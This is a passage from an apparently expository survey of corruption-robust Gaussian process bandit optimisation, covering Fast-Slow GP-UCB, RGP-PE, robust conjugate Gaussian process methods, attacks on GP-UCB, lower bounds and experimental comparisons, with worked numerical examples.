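In every column, corruption multiplies a term that grows with $\sqrt T$. Bogunovic and colleagues did not know whether this product was necessary. For separate options, *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) had already replaced the product with a sum, and later work did the same for kernels.

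### Why the random draw must stay hidden

The algorithm for known $C$ is deterministic, and its confidence interval is valid whatever the adversary sees, because the inequality behind it holds for any errors. Fast-Slow GP-UCB depends on the adversary not knowing in advance which copy will take the next reading. An adversary that knew would corrupt only the slow copy's readings. With $C = 100$, the slow copy takes about 100 of the 10,000 readings, so the adversary could make every one of them wrong by 1. The slow copy, which is meant to correct the fast one, would then have only false data. It does no harm if the adversary learns afterwards which copy took a reading, because the draw in the next round is independent.

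How the budget is counted matters for the same reason. The two copies usually choose different inputs, and the adversary can work out both, so it could prepare a false reading only at the slow copy's input. Because the budget counts the largest corruption prepared in each round, this uses the full size of the false reading every round but affects the learner in only one round out of $C$. If the budget counted only corruption at the measured input, the adversary would use budget only when the slow copy had a turn, and the slow copy's observations would again contain corruption totalling $C$.

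Lykouris and colleagues observe that deterministic learners are vulnerable to this, because an adversary that can predict the next choice can corrupt the best option only when the learner is about to try it. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Cai and Scarlett, 2020) shows that, even without noise and with $C$ known, every deterministic algorithm has a regret of at least order $C(\ln T)^{d/2}$ on some function for the squared-exponential kernel, and at least order $C^{\nu/(d+\nu)}T^{d/(d+\nu)}$ for Matérn kernels. For $\nu = 5/2$, two dimensions and $C = 10$, the Matérn rate is 215 at 10,000 rounds, compared with about 10 for the general lower bound.

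An adversary can cause this loss by hiding a peak. Suppose the function is flat except for a peak 0.0215 high, which the kernel class allows in about 22 separate places. Whenever the learner is about to measure on the peak, the adversary subtracts 0.0215, and its budget allows it to do this 464 times. To be sure of finding the peak, the learner would need more than 464 measurements in each of the 22 places, or more than 10,000 rounds in total. If it misses the peak in all 10,000 rounds, it loses $0.0215 \times 10{,}000 = 215$.

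Choosing a copy at random does not help the engineer if the operator can read the dial. When the two copies select different temperatures, the operator can tell from the dial which copy is in use before counting the parts. The guarantee for Fast-Slow GP-UCB then no longer applies, and the engineer has to use the algorithm with the wider interval, which requires a known limit on the total falsification.

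## Repeated measurement and elimination: a smaller price for corruption

When the engineer knows the corruption budget $C$, GP-UCB with the wider interval has a regret bound in which each unit of corruption adds $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$, or 500 at the reference numbers. The same false reading therefore adds more to the bound the longer the engineer runs the machine. Gupta, Koren and Talwar had already removed this effect in 2019 for learners with $K$ separate options. Their bound is the usual regret plus a term of order $KC$. Their algorithm computes fresh averages in each epoch and uses the averages from the previous epoch to decide which options to try.

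In 2021 Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues proved an additive bound for linear rewards with $d$ features, with a corruption term of order $Cd^{3/2}$. Kernels make the problem harder because, as Bogunovic and colleagues pointed out in 2020, a false reading also changes the model's predictions at many nearby inputs. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first additive bound for kernels, using an algorithm called Robust GP Phased Elimination (RGP-PE).

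RGP-PE's guarantee also holds against a stronger adversary than Fast-Slow GP-UCB's does. This adversary sees the chosen input before it decides on the corruption $c_t$, and only the corruption of that one reading counts against its budget, so the condition is $\sum_t|c_t| \le C$.

### What repetition changes

Suppose the operator subtracts 0.5 from one reading at 231 degrees, far from every other temperature the engineer has measured, and $\lambda = 1$. If this is the only reading there, the prediction falls by 0.25. If it is one of 24 readings, the prediction falls by $0.5/25 = 0.02$. To lower the prediction by 0.25 when there are 24 readings, the operator would have to subtract 0.5 from 13 of them, which uses 6.5 units of the budget instead of 0.5.

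RGP-PE replaces each reading with the average of all readings at the same input before it computes the posterior mean. This gives the same prediction as the ordinary formula, because the posterior mean already gives equal weight to all readings at one input, and averaging them first leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Bogunovic and colleagues present the averaging as a new, robust estimator, but their own proof uses this identity for the noise. The protection against corruption comes from the measurement plan, which makes the learner return to each input many times.

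The proof turns repetition into a narrower confidence interval. Suppose the learner takes $u$ measurements in an epoch, with at least $u_{\min}$ at every input it uses. For $\lambda = 1$, corruption then shifts the posterior mean at $x$ by at most

$$\frac{C\sqrt u}{u_{\min}}\,\sigma(x).$$

The older allowance was $C\sigma(x)$, so the new one is smaller whenever $u_{\min}$ exceeds $\sqrt u$. If the engineer divides 4,900 measurements equally among 50 temperatures, taking 98 at each, the new allowance is 0.71 times the old one. With 10 temperatures and 490 measurements at each, it is 0.14 times the old one. The learner should therefore use few different inputs, but enough to learn about the whole range.

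### The algorithm

RGP-PE has the same outline as Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, the elimination method for an unknown model error. It starts with a planned epoch length of $l = 2$ and all inputs in play:

1. Plan $l$ measurements without taking any. Assign each one to the remaining input with the largest $\sigma$, but recompute $\sigma$ only when the determinant $\det(I + \lambda^{-1}K)$ for the planned inputs has grown by more than a factor $\eta$ since the last time. Until then, every planned measurement goes to the same input.
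2. Measure at each planned input as often as the plan requires, and at least $\psi l$ times.
3. Compute the posterior from this epoch's readings alone. Give every remaining input the interval $\tilde\mu(x) \pm \big(\beta + C\sqrt u/(\psi l)\big)\sigma(x)$, where $u$ is the number of measurements actually taken and $\lambda$ is again 1.
4. Drop every input whose upper end lies below the highest lower end.
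5. Double $l$ and start again with the inputs that are left.

The determinant test limits how often the plan switches to another input. Half the logarithm of the determinant is the information gain from the planned measurements, so with $\eta = e$ the plan switches each time this gain grows by another half unit. Since the total gain cannot exceed $\gamma_T$, an epoch uses at most about $2\gamma_T$ different inputs, or 50 at the reference numbers.

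With $\lambda = 1$, the first visit to a temperature far from all others lasts 2 planned measurements, the second 6 and the third 16. The visits get longer because each additional measurement at the same temperature adds less information.

Without the minimum in step 2, some inputs would still get only a few measurements, in particular those that enter the plan just before the epoch ends. The theorem sets $\psi = \ln\eta/(2\gamma_T)$, which is $1/50$ here, so in an epoch with a planned length of 4,096 the engineer measures at least 82 times at each temperature used. With these extra measurements, an epoch lasts at most three times its planned length.

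With rare switching, the plan uses outdated values of $\sigma$. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that an outdated value is at most $\sqrt\eta$ times the current one, or about 1.65 times for $\eta = e$. The largest $\sigma$ remaining at the end of the epoch is therefore at most $\sqrt{\eta(2\lambda+1)\gamma_l/l}$, which is $\sqrt\eta$ times the bound for Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling.

The algorithm chooses the inputs for each epoch without using that epoch's readings, so the part of the confidence width that covers noise can be smaller. On a finite set of inputs, $\beta$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, without the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ that appears in the width for GP-UCB. A fine grid extends the result to continuous ranges.

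### The additive bound

With high probability, the regret of RGP-PE is at most of order

$$\beta\sqrt{T\gamma_T} + C\gamma_T^{3/2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. To see where the second term comes from, leave out the constants. After an epoch of length $l$, the confidence width is $\beta + C\gamma_T/\sqrt l$, and $\sigma$ is at most $\sqrt{\gamma_T/l}$ at every remaining input. Any input that survives is worse than the best one by at most the product of the two, $\beta\sqrt{\gamma_T/l} + C\gamma_T^{3/2}/l$. The next epoch has a few times $l$ measurements, so it adds about $\beta\sqrt{\gamma_Tl} + C\gamma_T^{3/2}$ to the regret. The corruption part is the same for every epoch, however long, because a longer epoch dilutes the same budget over more readings. There are at most $\log_2T$ epochs, which is 13 for 10,000 rounds.

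At the reference numbers, with $\beta$ set to 1 because it now contributes only logarithmic factors, the usual term is 500 and each unit of corruption adds 125. A budget of $C = 10$ therefore gives a corruption term of 1,250 and a total of 1,750, compared with 7,500 for GP-UCB with the wider interval. The corruption term reaches $T$ at $C = 80$, compared with $C = 20$ for GP-UCB. Over a million rounds, with $C = 10$ and $\gamma_T$ still at 25, the corruption term would remain 1,250, while the GP-UCB term would grow to 50,000.

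With the constants included, RGP-PE has the larger corruption term at 10,000 rounds. For $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = e$, the last line of its proof adds about 394,000 to the regret bound for each unit of corruption, while the older algorithm's bound adds 2,000. The usual term in the RGP-PE bound is another 455,000 or so times $\beta$. The theorem describes how regret grows in very long runs, but it doesn't give the engineer a usable figure for this run.

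The improvement also depends on the kernel. The new corruption term is smaller than the old one only if $\gamma_T$ is below $\sqrt T$, which is 100 at 10,000 rounds. For Matérn kernels in $d$ dimensions, the old term grows like $CT^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$ and the new one like $CT^{3d/(4\nu+2d)}$. The new term has the lower exponent if $\nu > d/2$, and it is sublinear for a fixed $C$ if $\nu > d/4$. The gain shrinks as the function gets rougher or the dimension rises, and disappears at $\nu = d/2$. For smaller $\nu$, the old corruption term grows more slowly than the new one, but the usual term in the older bound, $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, grows faster than $T$, so the whole older bound is uninformative.

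For the squared-exponential kernel, the corruption term changes from $C\sqrt{T(\log T)^d}$ to $C(\log T)^{3d/2}$. In two dimensions, this lowers the factor multiplying $C$ from about 920 to 780 at 10,000 rounds, and from about 13,800 to 2,600 at a million.

Bogunovic and colleagues also tried reducing the problem to a linear one. They approximate the kernel class with a finite set of features, treat the approximation error as model error, and run the 2021 algorithm for linear rewards. For the squared-exponential kernel, this gives nearly the same bound. For Matérn kernels the bound is always worse, because the approximation needs more than $\gamma_T$ features. With $\nu = 5/2$ in two dimensions, each unit of corruption adds about 250 to the regret bound with this method and 52 with RGP-PE.

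### Losses that remain unavoidable

Any learner can lose an amount proportional to $C$, and a learner that makes no random choices, such as RGP-PE, can lose more. Cai and Scarlett's hidden-peak argument shows how much more. If a peak of height $\epsilon$ can lie in any of $M$ places, the adversary can keep it hidden for about $MC/\epsilon$ rounds. In the worst case, this number equals $T$, so the regret is about $T\epsilon = CM$.

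The size of $M$ depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, $M$ is about $(\log T)^{d/2}$. For Matérn kernels, lower peaks can be narrower, so $M$ is about $\epsilon^{-d/\nu}$. Solving for $\epsilon$ then gives the rate $C^{\nu/(d+\nu)}T^{d/(d+\nu)}$. In two dimensions with $\nu = 5/2$, doubling the corruption budget $C$ raises this bound by 47%.

For deterministic learners, these results rule out a bound as good as the one for separate options, where corruption adds only a multiple of $C$ that does not grow with $T$. Bogunovic and colleagues call their bound for the squared-exponential kernel near-optimal because both it and the lower bound are $C$ times a power of $\log T$. But the powers differ, and in two dimensions with 10,000 rounds, the lower bound multiplies $C$ by about 9 and the upper bound by about 780.

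Part of this gap comes from an allowance that is larger than necessary. As with any posterior mean, the weights $w$ satisfy $\lambda\|w\|_2^2 \le \sigma^2(x)$, and readings at the same input have equal weights. If every input has at least $u_{\min}$ readings, no single weight can exceed $\sigma(x)/\sqrt{\lambda u_{\min}}$, so a total corruption of $C$ shifts the mean by at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{\lambda u_{\min}}}\,\sigma(x).$$

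With $u_{\min} = l/(2\gamma_T)$, the corruption part of the width falls from $C\gamma_T/\sqrt l$ to $C\sqrt{\gamma_T/l}$, up to constants. The rest of the proof then gives a corruption term of order $C\gamma_T$ instead of $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$. At the reference numbers with $C = 10$, this term is 250 instead of 1,250, again without constants.

The linear case supports this figure. For a linear kernel, $\gamma_T$ equals $d$ up to a logarithm, so the sharper term becomes $Cd$. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, report that He and colleagues reached this term in 2022 and that it matches the lower bound when the adversary sees the chosen option. If the choice stays hidden, a randomised learner can do better. Liu and colleagues' algorithm also achieves $Cd$, but without a minimum number of measurements per option, by drawing each option from a distribution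 that keeps the influence of any one reading small.

The table compares the corruption terms for a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $C = 10$. The bound for RGP-PE and the lower bound without corruption both contain the usual term, $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$.

| Dimension | Usual term | GP-UCB with wider interval, $C\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | RGP-PE, $C\gamma_T^{3/2}$ | Sharper allowance, $C\gamma_T$ | Lower bound of Cai and Scarlett |
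|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215 | 2,150 | 100 | 46 | 72 |
| 2 | 373 | 3,730 | 518 | 139 | 215 |
| 3 | 562 | 5,620 | 1,780 | 316 | 433 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,150 | 21,500 | 100,000 | 4,640 | 2,510 |

In the first three rows, the lower bound for corruption is higher than $C\gamma_T$. The two are consistent because the lower bound applies to the total regret, and the usual term is larger than either. This also means nobody has shown that a budget of 10 must make regret grow any faster in up to three dimensions. In two dimensions, the lower bound exceeds the usual term only when $C$ is above about 27.

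### How an attacker steers GP-UCB

Han and Scarlett (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, studied the problem from the attacker's side. Their attacker wants the learner to keep choosing inputs from a target region. It lowers readings outside the region and leaves those inside unchanged, so the learner sees a different function whose maximum lies in the region.

The attacker uses its budget only when the learner measures outside the region, and a learner with low regret soon stops measuring there. If the learner makes at most $N_0$ choices that are clearly worse than the false maximum, and the attacker never has to change a reading by more than $B_0$, the attack needs a budget of at most $B_0N_0$. A better guarantee on honest data therefore reduces the budget the attack needs. The theorem also requires the false function to satisfy the same norm bound as the real one,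 so the learner cannot tell from the readings that anything is wrong.

GP-UCB makes at most on the order of $\beta_T^2\gamma_T/\Delta^2$ choices that fall short of the false maximum by more than $\Delta$. With the reference numbers and $\Delta = 0.3$, this bound is about 6,900, which is most of the run. But the number grows slowly with $T$ for smooth kernels, and does not grow at all for a related elimination algorithm, so in a long enough run the attacker falsifies only a tiny share of the readings.

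Han and Scarlett describe three ways to lower the readings. A subtraction attack subtracts smooth bumps to remove the higher peaks outside the region, and a clipping attack caps every value outside the region at a fixed margin below the best value inside. Both require knowing the objective. Aggressive subtraction does not require this, because it subtracts the same large amount from every reading outside the region.

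### Experiments with attacks

Bogunovic and colleagues tested clipping, aggressive subtraction and two simpler attacks. One of the simpler attacks lowers the reading to $-1$ whenever the learner measures at one of the three or five best remaining inputs, and the other reverses the reading's sign. They compared RGP-PE with ordinary GP-UCB and with RGP-UCB, their name for GP-UCB with the wider interval.

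The first of the two objectives was a random function on a two-dimensional grid of 100 points. In the second, a simulated robot pushes an object towards a target, and the learner chooses from 100 random combinations of robot position and push duration. The score is 5 minus the object's final distance from the target. Each run had 50,000 rounds, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a corruption budget of 50 or 100, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs.

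Without an attack, GP-UCB did well on both objectives. On the random function, clipping, aggressive subtraction and both versions of the attack on the best inputs made its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Aggressive subtraction took 1 off each reading it changed, so a budget of 50 was enough for only 50 false readings, a thousandth of the total. On the robot task, only the attacks on the three or five best inputs had this effect.

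RGP-PE withstood all five attacks on both objectives and had narrowed the choice to a single input by the end of its thirteenth epoch. The researchers also tried attackers that wait until the robust algorithms have begun to rule out inputs. Against these attackers, with a budget of 100, RGP-PE kept an input slightly worse than the best in two runs on the robot task.

RGP-UCB also withstood every attack and generally had lower regret than RGP-PE, although its theoretical guarantee is weaker. Bogunovic and colleagues suggest that the analysis of RGP-UCB may be loose, or that RGP-PE's constants outweigh its better growth rate. The constants in the proof make the second explanation plausible, and a phased elimination algorithm for linear rewards had shown similar weaknesses in practice.

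The theorems do not cover these runs. The researchers found the theoretical widths too cautious and multiplied the allowance for corruption by 0.1, after replacing RGP-PE's allowance with the simpler $C/\sqrt u$. They also measured every input used at least half as many times as the planned epoch length, a far higher minimum than the theorem's. The results show that modest allowances can stop these particular attacks, but an attacker who knew about the smaller allowance might find a better attack.

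RGP-PE also requires $C$ as an input. If the operator's total falsification exceeds the value the engineer entered, an epoch may eliminate the best temperature, and no later epoch can restore it. If the value is too high, each unit of excess adds 125 to the bound, even when no reading is falsified. Bogunovic and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to unknown $C$ much as in the linear case, but they do not work out the extension.

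A single gross error can also use up a budget for the total size of the corruption. If the operator types 95 instead of 0.95, that error uses 94 units, more than the 80 at which the bound for RGP-PE stops being informative. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) therefore limits the number of corrupted readings and allows each to be arbitrarily large.

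## A few corrupted observations of unlimited size

*Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) proves regret bounds that depend on the number of corrupted observations, $T_c$, but not on the size of the errors.

### Why one huge error is enough

Suppose all readings so far are honest, and the operator then adds an error $c$ to a reading at $x_c$. The posterior mean at any input $x$ moves by

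$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,x_c)}{\sigma^2(x_c)+\lambda}\;c,$$

where the covariance and the variance come from the model before this reading. The fraction depends only on where the engineer has measured, so the shift grows in proportion to $c$ without limit. Many honest readings nearby make the fraction small, but a larger error makes up for that.

Suppose the machine has three settings, 201, 231 and 261 degrees, with true shares of 0.88, 0.95 and 0.60, and readings at one setting do not affect the estimates at the others. The engineer subtracts 0.80 from each share and sets $\lambda = 1$. If the operator types 95 for a reading at 261, GP-UCB keeps choosing 261 for about 270 rounds, until correct readings have diluted the error. This adds about 94 to the regret. An error of 3,500 would keep GP-UCB at 261 for all 10,000 rounds. If the operator instead types −95 for a reading at 231, GP-UCB with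 a fixed confidence width never chooses that setting again, as happened after the smaller false readings in the example with two settings. If errors can have any size, no finite widening of the confidence interval is safe.

Ezzerg and colleagues consider an adversary that sees the chosen input $x_t$ and can then replace the observation with any number, but only in $T_c$ rounds. This limit does not replace the budget for total corruption size, because an error of 0.001 in each of 10,000 rounds uses only 10 units of that budget but corrupts every observation.

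### A Gaussian process that discounts extreme readings

The algorithms use a robust conjugate Gaussian process (RCGP), which Altamirano and colleagues proposed in 2024 for ordinary regression. It gives each reading a weight that depends on how far the reading lies from a centre $g(x)$, the value the learner expects at $x$. Ezzerg and colleagues use a weight with a flat central part of half-width $L$. Scaled to a maximum of 1, it is

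$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |y-g(x)| \le L,\\[4pt] \Big(1 + \dfrac{(|y-g(x)|-L)^2}{q^2}\Big)^{-1/2} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $q$ sets how quickly the weight falls outside the flat part. The posterior still has a closed form:

$$\mu^R_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda J)^{-1}(y_{1:t}-m), \qquad \sigma^R_t(x)^2 = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda J)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

The matrix $J$ is diagonal with entries $1/v_i^2$, so the model treats a reading with weight $v_i$ as if its noise variance were $\lambda/v_i^2$. The vector $m$ is a small correction, which is zero for readings in the flat part and never larger than $\lambda/q$.

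Take $\lambda = 1$, $L = 2$, $q = 1$ and a centre of zero, and suppose the engineer has one reading of 95 at a temperature far from all others. Subtracting 0.80 leaves 94.2, and the RCGP gives this reading an effective noise variance of about 8,500. The RCGP then predicts 0.01 at that temperature, whereas an ordinary Gaussian process would predict 47. The RCGP's standard deviation there also stays close to 1 instead of falling to 0.71, and this remaining uncertainty is a reason to measure there again.

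The most harmful single reading in this example is about 2.6, just outside the flat part. It raises the prediction to 1.48. Above 2.6, larger readings do less harm, so an operator who knows the algorithm would choose moderate errors.

The original weight of Altamirano and colleagues has no flat part and starts to fall at the centre, so uncorrupted readings also lose weight if the centre is wrong. With the flat part, every reading within $L$ of the centre gets full weight. If all uncorrupted readings are that close, the model fitted to them is exactly the ordinary Gaussian process. Ezzerg and colleagues call this the plateau condition, and their proofs depend on it.

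### A fixed centre

The simpler of the two algorithms, FC-RCGP-UCB ("FC" for "fixed centre"), sets $g(x) = 0$ and makes the flat part wide enough to include every uncorrupted observation. If $k(x,x)\le1$, this means $L = B + N_T$, where $N_T$ bounds the size of the noise in all $T$ rounds with high probability. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, $N_T$ is about $5s$ at $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

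The proof compares the RCGP with an ideal model that uses only the honest readings. Let $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ be the mean and standard deviation of that model. Then

$$|\mu^R_t(x) - \mu_{h,t}(x)| \le C_w\sqrt{T_c}\;\sigma_{h,t}(x).$$

This has the same form as the inequality for an ordinary Gaussian process, because the weights limit the effect of each false reading, and a vector of $T_c$ bounded errors has a length that grows like $\sqrt{T_c}$. The constant $C_w$ grows with $L$, and the proof gives $C_w$ a value of at least 3 when $B$, $\lambda$, $q$ and the largest noise all equal 1.

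The engineer cannot compute $\sigma_h$ without knowing which readings are honest. The computable value $\sigma^R$ is at most as large, because the false readings also reduce it. Ezzerg and colleagues prove that $\sigma_h \le \Psi(T_c)\,\sigma^R$ with

$$\Psi(n) = \sqrt{1 + \frac{n\kappa}{\lambda} + \Big(\frac{n\kappa}{\lambda}\Big)^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the kernel's values. FC-RCGP-UCB then selects

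$$x_t = \arg\max_x\; \mu^R_{t-1}(x) + \big(\beta_t + C_w\sqrt{T_c}\big)\,\Psi(T_c)\,\sigma^R_{t-1}(x).$$

### An adaptive centre and how to exploit it

With a fixed centre and $L = 2$, the model gives full weight to a false reading of 1, even where hundreds of uncorrupted readings average 0.15. A narrower flat part around the current prediction would discount such a reading, but the operator could then use false readings to move the centre. If early false readings have lowered the prediction at 231 degrees from 0.95 to 0.70, an uncorrupted reading of 0.95 is 0.25 from the centre. With $L = 0.10$ and $q = 0.05$, the model assigns that reading ten times the usual noise variance, while giving full weight to a false reading of 0.70.

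To prevent this, Ezzerg and colleagues fit two models to the same data in A2-RCGP-UCB (for "anchor-adapt"). The anchor model keeps its centre at zero, so false readings can move its predictions only by a limited amount. The acquisition model uses the anchor's posterior mean as its centre and chooses the next input. Its flat part has to cover the anchor's largest possible error as well as the noise:

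$$L = \big(\beta_T + C_w\sqrt{T_c}\big)\,\Psi(T_c)\sqrt\kappa + N_T.$$

This safeguard makes the flat part very wide. With one corrupted reading, $C_w = 3$ and the other quantities set to 1, $L$ is 7.9 for the adaptive centre and 2 for the fixed centre. The benefit of a narrow flat part therefore does not appear in the theorem, and the guarantee is weaker for the adaptive centre than for the fixed one.

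### What the theorems give

Ezzerg and colleagues prove three theorems. Without corruption ($T_c = 0$), both algorithms have the usual GP-UCB bound, $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. With $T_c$ corrupted readings, the regret is at most of order

$$\Psi(T_c)\big(1+\sqrt{T_c}\big)\,\beta_T\sqrt{T(\gamma_T+T_c)} \quad\text{(fixed centre)},$$

$$\big(1+T_c\Psi(T_c)^2\big)\,\beta_T\sqrt{T(\gamma_T+T_c)} \quad\text{(adaptive centre)},$$

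up to logarithmic factors. The term $\gamma_T + T_c$ arises because each corrupted round may add up to $\kappa$ to the sum of variances without helping the ideal model to learn anything.

The thresholds follow from counting powers of $T_c$ and $T$. For a squared-exponential kernel, $\gamma_T$ and $\beta_T$ grow logarithmically, and $\Psi(T_c)$ grows like $T_c$. The fixed-centre bound grows like $T_c\cdot\sqrt{T_c}\cdot\sqrt{T\,T_c} = T_c^2\sqrt T$, which is sublinear if $T_c$ grows more slowly than $T^{1/4}$. The adaptive-centre bound grows like $T_c\cdot T_c^2\cdot\sqrt{T\,T_c} = T_c^{7/2}\sqrt T$, so its threshold is $T^{1/7}$. At 10,000 rounds, these thresholds are 10 and 3.7 corrupted readings.

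The table gives the bounds at the reference numbers with $\kappa = \lambda$. It uses $\beta_T = 1$, as for a random objective, because the width then grows only logarithmically.

| Corrupted readings | Fixed centre | Adaptive centre | Fixed centre with a smaller $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,770 | 2,040 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 5,200 | 21,200 | 2,890 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 657,000 | 8,170 |

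With ten corrupted readings, the fixed-centre bound is uninformative even though $T^{1/4}$ is 10. The $T^{1/4}$ threshold only describes how fast $T_c$ may grow as runs get longer. For a fixed function in the kernel class, where the reference width is 5, every entry is five times larger, and the guarantee covers at most one corrupted reading.

The last column uses a sharper factor, because $\Psi$ is larger than necessary. Suppose that $\kappa = \lambda = 1$ and that all $n$ false readings are at one unexplored temperature and count in full. They reduce the variance there from 1 to $1/(1+n)$, so $\sigma_h$ is $\sqrt{1+n}$ times $\sigma^R$. For $n = 10$ the ratio is 3.3, while $\Psi(10)$ is 10.5.

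No other arrangement is worse. Let $w$ be the vector of the ideal model's covariances between $f(x)$ and the values at the $n$ falsified inputs. The covariance matrix of those $n$ values is at least $ww^\top/\sigma_h^2$ (the difference has no negative eigenvalues), and inserting this into the formula for the posterior variance gives

$$\sigma^R(x)^2 \ge \frac{\sigma_h^2(x)}{1+\|w\|_2^2/(\lambda\sigma_h^2(x))} \ge \frac{\sigma_h^2(x)}{1+n\kappa/\lambda}.$$

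The last step uses $\|w\|_2^2 \le n\kappa\sigma_h^2(x)$. Replacing $\Psi$ with $\sqrt{1+n\kappa/\lambda}$ makes the fixed-centre bound grow like $T_c^{3/2}\sqrt T$ and raises its threshold from $T^{1/4}$ to $T^{1/3}$. The adaptive-centre threshold rises from $T^{1/7}$ to $T^{1/5}$. Ezzerg and colleagues suspected that their factor was loose, because their algorithms handled $T^{1/3}$ corruptions in experiments. They calculate that the thresholds would be $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{1/3}$ if the learner could compute $\sigma_h$ directly.

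Rougher kernels lower the thresholds. For a fixed function in a Matérn class with $\nu = 5/2$, the published condition for the fixed centre allows $T_c$ to grow like $T^{0.21}$ in one dimension and $T^{0.14}$ in two, but allows no growth in five or more dimensions.

Ezzerg and colleagues describe the robustness as free because the bound without corruption equals that of GP-UCB. The weights indeed have no effect as long as every reading lies in the flat part, but the selection rule also contains $T_c$, which the engineer has to set in advance. If the engineer sets it to 10 as a precaution and no reading is corrupted, the algorithm still explores with the wider interval, and the bound is about 21,900 instead of 500.

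### Experiments with false readings and crashes

Ezzerg and colleagues compared their algorithms with GP-UCB, a version of GP-UCB based on a Student-t process, and DiagnosticsGP, a method that discards suspected outliers. They ran each experiment with 10 random seeds and let the adversary corrupt about $T^{1/3}$ observations.

The first task was the Forrester function, a standard one-dimensional test problem, with a noise variance of 1 and five uncorrupted starting points. In runs of 30 rounds without corruption, both new algorithms had almost the same regret as GP-UCB and did slightly better than the other two robust methods. In runs of 100 rounds, an adversary who knew the optimum falsified about five readings at the first opportunities, reporting a fixed low value near the optimum and a fixed high value far from it. GP-UCB had the highest regret, and A2-RCGP-UCB kept its regret low. DiagnosticsGP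 also did well and sometimes beat A2-RCGP-UCB in runs with extremely large errors, because it removes an outlier completely, whereas the RCGP still gives it a little influence.

In the second task, the algorithms chose the learning rate and weight decay of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Each evaluation trained the network for four epochs, and the objective was its accuracy on held-out images. In about five of the 140 rounds, a simulated crash produced a score of −2. The adversary caused these crashes as early as it could, whatever settings the algorithm had chosen. GP-UCB often avoided good regions because of a crash there, while the RCGP methods and DiagnosticsGP found good settings.

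The last task was Lunar Lander, which involved tuning the 36 parameters of a simulated spacecraft's controller. The score was the average reward over four episodes, and about seven of the 300 readings were false rewards of −1,000. No method had settled on a solution by the end. The RCGP methods had lower regret than GP-UCB, while the Student-t process and DiagnosticsGP had higher regret. Ezzerg and colleagues suggest that DiagnosticsGP discards too many uncorrupted readings when there are many dimensions, but did not test this.

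The algorithms in these experiments differed from those in the theorems. They estimated $T_c$ as the number of readings outside the flat part, fixed the bound on the function at 1 even for larger functions, and used $\sigma^R$ directly in place of $\sigma_h$. Setting $T_c$ to zero in the confidence width also worked well. One rule for choosing $L$ used the 95% quantile of the readings' distances from their median, which places about one reading in twenty outside the flat part even if all are uncorrupted.

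The software also rescaled the readings to mean zero and variance one. If it computes the mean and variance from all the data, a single error of a million would make the uncorrupted readings almost identical after rescaling. The errors in the experiments were much smaller. On CIFAR-10, five crashes with a score of −2 changed the readings by at most 15 in total, which an algorithm with a budget for total corruption could have allowed for. None of the baselines was such an algorithm, so the experiments do not compare the two approaches.

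### Student-t models and outlier removal

A common alternative is to assume a different noise distribution, such as a Student-t distribution. It gives extreme values a much higher probability than a normal distribution does, so a reading of 95 is plausible as rare noise and can leave the model's prediction almost unchanged. The posterior then has no closed form, so the learner has to approximate it.

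The Student-t process in the experiments avoids this approximation but gives less protection. It treats the overall scale of the function and the noise as random, but this scale cancels out of the posterior mean when the kernel settings are fixed. The mean is then the same weighted sum of the readings as in an ordinary Gaussian process, so a huge error shifts the prediction just as far, although it also increases the stated uncertainty.

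DiagnosticsGP comes from Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*. After the first ten rounds, their method does the following in every second round:

1. Fit a Gaussian process with Student-t noise to all readings.
2. Mark every reading that falls in the outer tails of the predicted distribution, with a cut-off at 5%.
3. If more than half the readings are marked, assume that the check has failed and keep them all. Otherwise, set the marked ones aside.
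4. Fit an ordinary Gaussian process to the remaining readings and choose the next input by expected improvement.

The method never deletes a reading permanently, because later data often show that an apparent outlier was correct. Checking for outliers in every round can waste measurements. If the method discards the latest reading, its model loses that information, so it is likely to choose the same input again.

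Martinez-Cantin and colleagues tested the method on minimising random functions of eight variables, with 10% or 20% of the readings replaced by random high values. Standard Bayesian optimisation got stuck, while their method came close to the results without outliers and beat the models that rely on Student-t noise alone. Their method also beat the standard one at tuning a neural network that generates images of digits, even without added outliers, perhaps because short training runs sometimes give misleading scores. Performance on that task dropped with 20% outliers.

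At 10,000 rounds, 20% would be 2,000 outliers, while the threshold $T^{1/4}$ is 10. But these outliers appeared at random and were not aimed at the best inputs, and the method has no regret bound. It can also discard true results. In a simulation of a walking robot, it classified some real falls as outliers because the sudden drops in score did not fit the smooth model.

### Heavy-tailed noise

In some applications, the noise itself produces large errors. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, mention delays in data networks and prices in finance as examples. They assume that the readings are correct on average and that $\mathbb{E}|y_t|^{1+\alpha} \le v$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the variance is finite, but extreme values may still be far more common than under a normal distribution.

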